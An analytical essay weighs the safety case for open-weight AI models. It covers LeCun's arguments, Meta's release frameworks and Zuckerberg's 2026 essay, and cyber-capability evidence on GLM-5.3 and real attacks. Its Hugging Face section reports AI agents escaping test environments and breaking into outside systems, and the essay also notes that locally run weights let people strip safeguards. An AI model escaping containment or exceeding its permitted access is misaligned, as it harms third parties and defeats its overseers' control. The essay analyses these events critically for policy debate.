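LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that AI might resemble the printing press and bring a new renaissance. By June 2026 he was using the comparison to criticize the US government, which had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he likened this to banning the printing press. He did accept some limits, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Both models are closed, so he was defending access to AI in general.

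French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* has the fullest version of LeCun's argument, which he made at the VivaTech fair in Paris. He said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist the printing press, which went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He called people who would block language models as too dangerous "medieval obscurantist".

The comparison between the printing press and language models holds in some ways. Both make existing knowledge easier to get, and both weaken the people who used to control it. Those people have their own interests, so it is reasonable to distrust them when they say that the public can't handle the technology. Nobody in the fifteenth century could have listed the benefits of printing in advance, and the same is true of language models today.

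But a book gives every reader the same text, while a model can answer a reader's particular question, and software built around it can run the programs it writes. Printers also produced witch-hunting manuals as well as Bibles. The history therefore supports the view that printing was worth its harms, which is the net-safety claim, but not the view that it did no harm. The conclusion also depends largely on the choice of comparison. Someone who compared models to explosives would conclude that governments should license them.

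In Seoul, LeCun also said that AI development, given proper safety standards, is safer than building jet aircraft. That comparison counts against his argument, because aircraft became safe under regulators who certify designs, investigate crashes and can ground a whole fleet, while no one can withdraw every copy of an open model from use.

### Better AI for the defenders

TIME asked LeCun what made him sure that attackers would not gain the upper hand. He said that society should progress fast enough for "the bad guys" to trail behind. Then it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", much as countries have police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open models would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that guns are a much bigger danger to them than AI. This answer weakens his case, because guns are an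 example of widely shared weapons failing to keep people safe.

At the UN, LeCun said that the defenders were "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous, but offered no evidence. His argument that anyone with a system that finds weaknesses can use it to repair their own systems is sound. He told senators in 2023 that by sharing current tools, the United States could improve its models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. But open release gives defenders no head start, because adversaries can download the weights on the same day as everyone else. The defenders' lead has to come from more computing power, more skilled people or stronger models that someone has kept closed.

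At the same hearing, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding agreed that openness helps technology spread, but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). He thought ChatGPT's programming interface struck a balance, since OpenAI could set rules while researchers could still experiment.

### Did anyone fix spam?

At VivaTech, LeCun also dismissed doomsday security scenarios by pointing to email, which he said brought spam and scams that "we" then fixed. The comparison has some merit, since providers built filters instead of shutting email down, and email remained useful. Much AI-written phishing has to pass through the same filters.

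"Fixed" is too strong, though. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) summarises research by the security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago, which found that AI now generates over half of these emails and makes them more convincing and harder to detect. This is close to what OpenAI worried about in 2019, though it happened several years and several model generations later. The figure doesn't show whether people lose more money to fraud than before, or how much of the email comes from open models.

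Filters work because messages pass through a provider's servers, and because providers could learn from billions of attempts that mostly did little damage. Neither is true when someone makes abuse images on his own computer, and the victims are harmed before any defence can adapt. Engineered epidemics would do too much damage for a society to learn to stop them through repeated experience.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

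The science writer Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, jokes that people who shrug off doomsday predictions will "be wrong exactly once". Orsi does not expect AI to wipe out humanity within a decade, but the joke illustrates a problem with arguing from a clean record. Two calculations show how large the problem is. In both, a catastrophe means something like a mass-casualty attack traced to an open model, and excludes lesser harms, some of which have already occurred.

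The first question is how high the risk could be given that no catastrophe has happened yet. About 3.8 years have passed since Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. If catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−3.8*r*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.8. At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.8 a year, or one catastrophe every 15 months. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be close to zero. But it would take about 30 years without a catastrophe to lower the limit to one a decade.

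The second concerns how far the record should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks open models are equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that if they are dangerous, there was a 30 per cent chance that major harm would have appeared by now. The 30 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured it. Out of 100 possible worlds, open models are dangerous in 50, and in 35 of those no major harm would have appeared yet. None would have appeared in the 50 safe worlds either. The absence of major harm therefore lowers the chance that open models are dangerous from 50 per cent to 35 in 85, or about 41 per cent.

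If a dangerous world instead had a 90 per cent chance of showing harm by now, the same absence of harm would cut the odds to about 9 per cent. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for dangers that should have appeared quickly, such as disinformation. Fake text is easy to make, and Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, named distrust in elections as an immediate harm at the 2023 hearing. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, which take time and skill to build.

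Rising capability weakens both estimates. The first calculation gives a month of the original LLaMA the same weight as a month of the far stronger models of 2026. If only the models of the past year could enable a catastrophe, the relevant record is one year long and the ceiling rises to about three catastrophes a year. In the second calculation, a danger that began recently would have had less time to result in a catastrophe. If the chance of seeing one by now is 10 per cent rather than 30, a clean record lowers the probability that the danger is real only from 50 per cent to about 47.

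## Meta's revised case and the cyber evidence, 2025 to 2026

The absence of significant harm from earlier open-weight models becomes less reassuring as models improve. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, bases release decisions on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet done harm with it.

### Thresholds, then caution

The framework covers catastrophic cyberattacks and catastrophic chemical or biological attacks. Meta describes specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company with good defences. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one of these outcomes, Meta classes the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would help an attacker significantly but not be enough for the whole attack, Meta classes the risk as high and does not release the model until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

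The word "uniquely" makes the strictest threshold depend on what else is available. Once a rival has released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. NTIA's method had a similar weakness, since each release raised the baseline for the next.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name a model or a particular danger. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the first model from his new Superintelligence Labs would be proprietary, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. It is unclear how much safety concerns influenced this decision. Llama's reception had been middling, and a company that wants to sell access to a model has a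 commercial reason to keep the weights private.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta built it for local agents, programs that carry out tasks on the user's own machine. Zuckerberg also promised developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released its weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*).

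Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. It also tested the model for the most severe risks under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and found the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in a separate document and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the model before the full report was available. The announcement directs developers to tools for further training, the method someone would also use to remove the safety training.

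### The balance-of-power argument

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the day Muse Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was releasing such models. He left out the test from his 2024 letter, which was whether a model lets people do more harm than Google does. He now counts cyberattacks and "biorisk" among the important concerns about AI, and argues that society will be safest if no one person, company or government has far better AI than everyone else. This is the net-safety claim, and he does not say that open models have done no significant harm.

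In his thought experiment, one person with a superintelligent system for cybersecurity could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he argues, every system would become more secure because people would use the AI to find and repair the flaws. But repairs would take time even if everyone had the AI. A hospital, for example, has to test each repair, install it on every machine and sometimes replace equipment that its maker no longer supports.

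Zuckerberg seems to recognise the problem, because his near-term proposals give defenders a head start. He wants AI companies to share unfinished versions of new models with the US government and send engineers to help it secure critical systems. He accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. This is more careful than LeCun's assurance that defenders are already ahead, and it means that equal access alone is not enough, at least for now. He also asks companies to help police identify people who misuse their systems, which they can do only for models they host.

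Chan and Ortutay quote two critics. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubted that Meta or anyone else could control AI far smarter than people, and called for a pause. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open models helps people protect voting and benefits systems from AI-powered hacking, but objected that a world running on Meta's models would mostly benefit Meta.

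### Waiting for harmful examples

Zuckerberg is more tentative about chemical and biological attacks, and says there are few precedents to show how likely they are. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this "has rarely become a significant issue", perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He says he would adjust the strategy if "harmful examples emerge".

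Those decades passed without capable AI, so their relevance to the future depends on why attacks were rare. AI may change little if hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, but it could change a great deal if some people wanted to and lacked only the skill that a model could supply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was not after money. It had trained scientists and ample funds but still failed to make an effective biological weapon, which suggests that skill was at least part of the barrier.

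Waiting for examples of harm makes more sense when a decision can be reversed, and Meta can't reverse an open release. If an attack took two years to prepare, for example, people would have downloaded two more years' worth of stronger models by the time investigators traced it to a model, and nobody could recall those either.

Zuckerberg replies that governments should limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, because he expects physical goods to be easier to control than knowledge. He also wants society to develop cures and vaccines faster, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to speed up testing and approval.

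Controls on materials are the stronger part of this reply. They work whichever model an attacker uses, and a government can tighten them after a release. But Meta can't put them in place, and Zuckerberg does not propose to hold models back until someone does. Such controls are also likely to work better against chemical weapons, which take large quantities of ingredients, than against a virus that can multiply from a small sample. Faster cures would save lives in an outbreak, but mostly after people had begun to fall ill, and Miotti's 2024 objection that treatments act much more slowly than viruses still applies.

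Meta's practice is stricter than the rule in the essay. The company tests its models for severe risks before release, and under the 2025 framework a bad result was enough to withhold a model, even if no one had been harmed. Zuckerberg also says companies should keep reducing chemical and biological risks in their models. He may therefore mean the rule mainly as advice to governments considering restrictions.

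In the essay, Zuckerberg also announces that Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them, because he does not want to be the "sole decision-maker". This could slow a reckless release. But as he acknowledges, Meta is a founder-controlled company, and its directors owe their seats to his votes.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Zuckerberg cites a recent incident as evidence that open models improve security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face and other companies dealing with such incidents relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

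This is good evidence that defenders find open models useful. A company that has just been hacked may well prefer a model it can run on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to an outside firm. But Zuckerberg doesn't say which model Hugging Face used or what it found, and he gives no reason to think a closed model would have done worse.

He also leaves out who caused the intrusion. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the intrusion because the failure happened in OpenAI's own testing. Other developers had similar failures that summer. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, says that Anthropic and independent security researchers also revealed cases of agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems. The researchers' work concerned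 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Aguirre counted at least three times that AI models had hacked other companies, and one of the models was Meta's.

These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that keeping a model closed makes it safe. They tell us less about misuse, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to steal from Hugging Face, and the main worry about open release is that people will deliberately misuse a model that no one monitors. Keeping a model closed also helps somewhat after an accident, since OpenAI can shut down its own agents and redesign its tests.

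### GLM-5.3

Four days after Zuckerberg's essay, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks, while selected security partners tested the model and Z.ai strengthened its controls. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2, a much weaker model. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which, unlike Meta's licence, doesn't list forbidden uses.

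On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic published its analysis twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was strong at building, without human help, complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system).

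Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it had considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were about 12 and 14 per cent, and chance could easily explain the gap. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to trusted defenders. Less than five months later, a model with similar results on this test was free to download.

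A browser exploit is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 did less well at combining the parts. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading models.

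Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than Claude's. This matters most when people use the model through an online service, because people who run the weights themselves can bypass the safeguards. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, made this point about the earlier GLM-5.2.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and Z.ai's are cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also chose the tests and supplied the model for comparison. CAISI is part of a government competing with China over AI. But Z.ai agreed with both on the main point. It published a score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities,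 which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5. A developer has its own reasons to boast, but there is little reason to doubt that the model is capable when its developer, a competitor and a rival government all reach that conclusion.

Fasano and colleagues concede that these abilities can also help people secure their systems. Alongside the model, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. However, the largest figure for the benefit to defenders comes from a closed model. Anthropic reports that its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Finding a flaw doesn't repair it, but the partners got a head start of several months, which they would not have had if the model had been released openly on the first day.

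The results weaken the argument that open models add little to what attackers already have. In Meta's 2024 trials, the Llama model gave no significant uplift over web search. In 2026 an attacker could not easily switch to a closed model of equal ability, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and put safeguards on the Claude models it sold to the public. Unless those barriers are useless, GLM-5.3 gives some attackers an ability they would otherwise lack. Exploit counts do not measure how much harm they will do with it.

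### A shrinking gap

GLM-5.3 was part of a steady improvement in open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in a CAISI evaluation published by NIST.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, published in September 2026, puts the general lag between open and closed models at about four months and presents it as good news. The short lag benefits many users, but it also makes the record of earlier, weaker open models a poorer guide to the harm that newer ones could cause.

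Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, introduces the report by saying that a case that hides its weak points "is an advertisement". One weak point the report acknowledges is that 26 per cent of the 1,411 developers surveyed named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models. Only the cost of computing was a more common concern. These answers reflect the risk to a company that builds a product on the model and do not measure how often criminals use the same weights to attack someone else.

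A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on national security and law, accepts that the most dangerous capabilities will spread. It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It says they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". This supports Zuckerberg's emphasis on defence, but for a much gloomier reason. If the commentary is right, restricting open models would achieve little even if the models did a lot of harm.

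### Attacks outside the test environment

To count as documented harm, an attack needs a real victim rather than a test machine, and evidence of which model the attacker used. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported a case with both. Hackers had emailed Ukrainian officials malware called LAMEHUG, which sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. These commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents. The evidence about the model is strong because the requests were written into the malware. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that the hackers belonged to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, and it did not quantify the losses.

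The attackers behind the LAMEHUG malware used an open model, Qwen, against real targets, but the model probably added little. It generated commands to list and copy files, which are simple enough that the attackers could have written them in advance. They also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut off their access.

Early reports of such attacks can be wrong. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight model from OpenAI. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built, and it had no victims.

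In June 2026 Axios reported that the AI-made exploits and malware appearing in real attacks were still not very good. This is reassuring about the models available at the time, but GLM-5.3 came out two months later. By early December its weights had been public for little more than three months, and companies can take longer than that to notice a break-in, let alone trace the software behind it.

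Misuse of closed models is also easier to discover. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic knew this because the group used accounts on its service. Nobody can monitor a model on an attacker's own computer in the same way, so counts of reported attacks will tend to make open models look safer, relative to closed ones, than they are.
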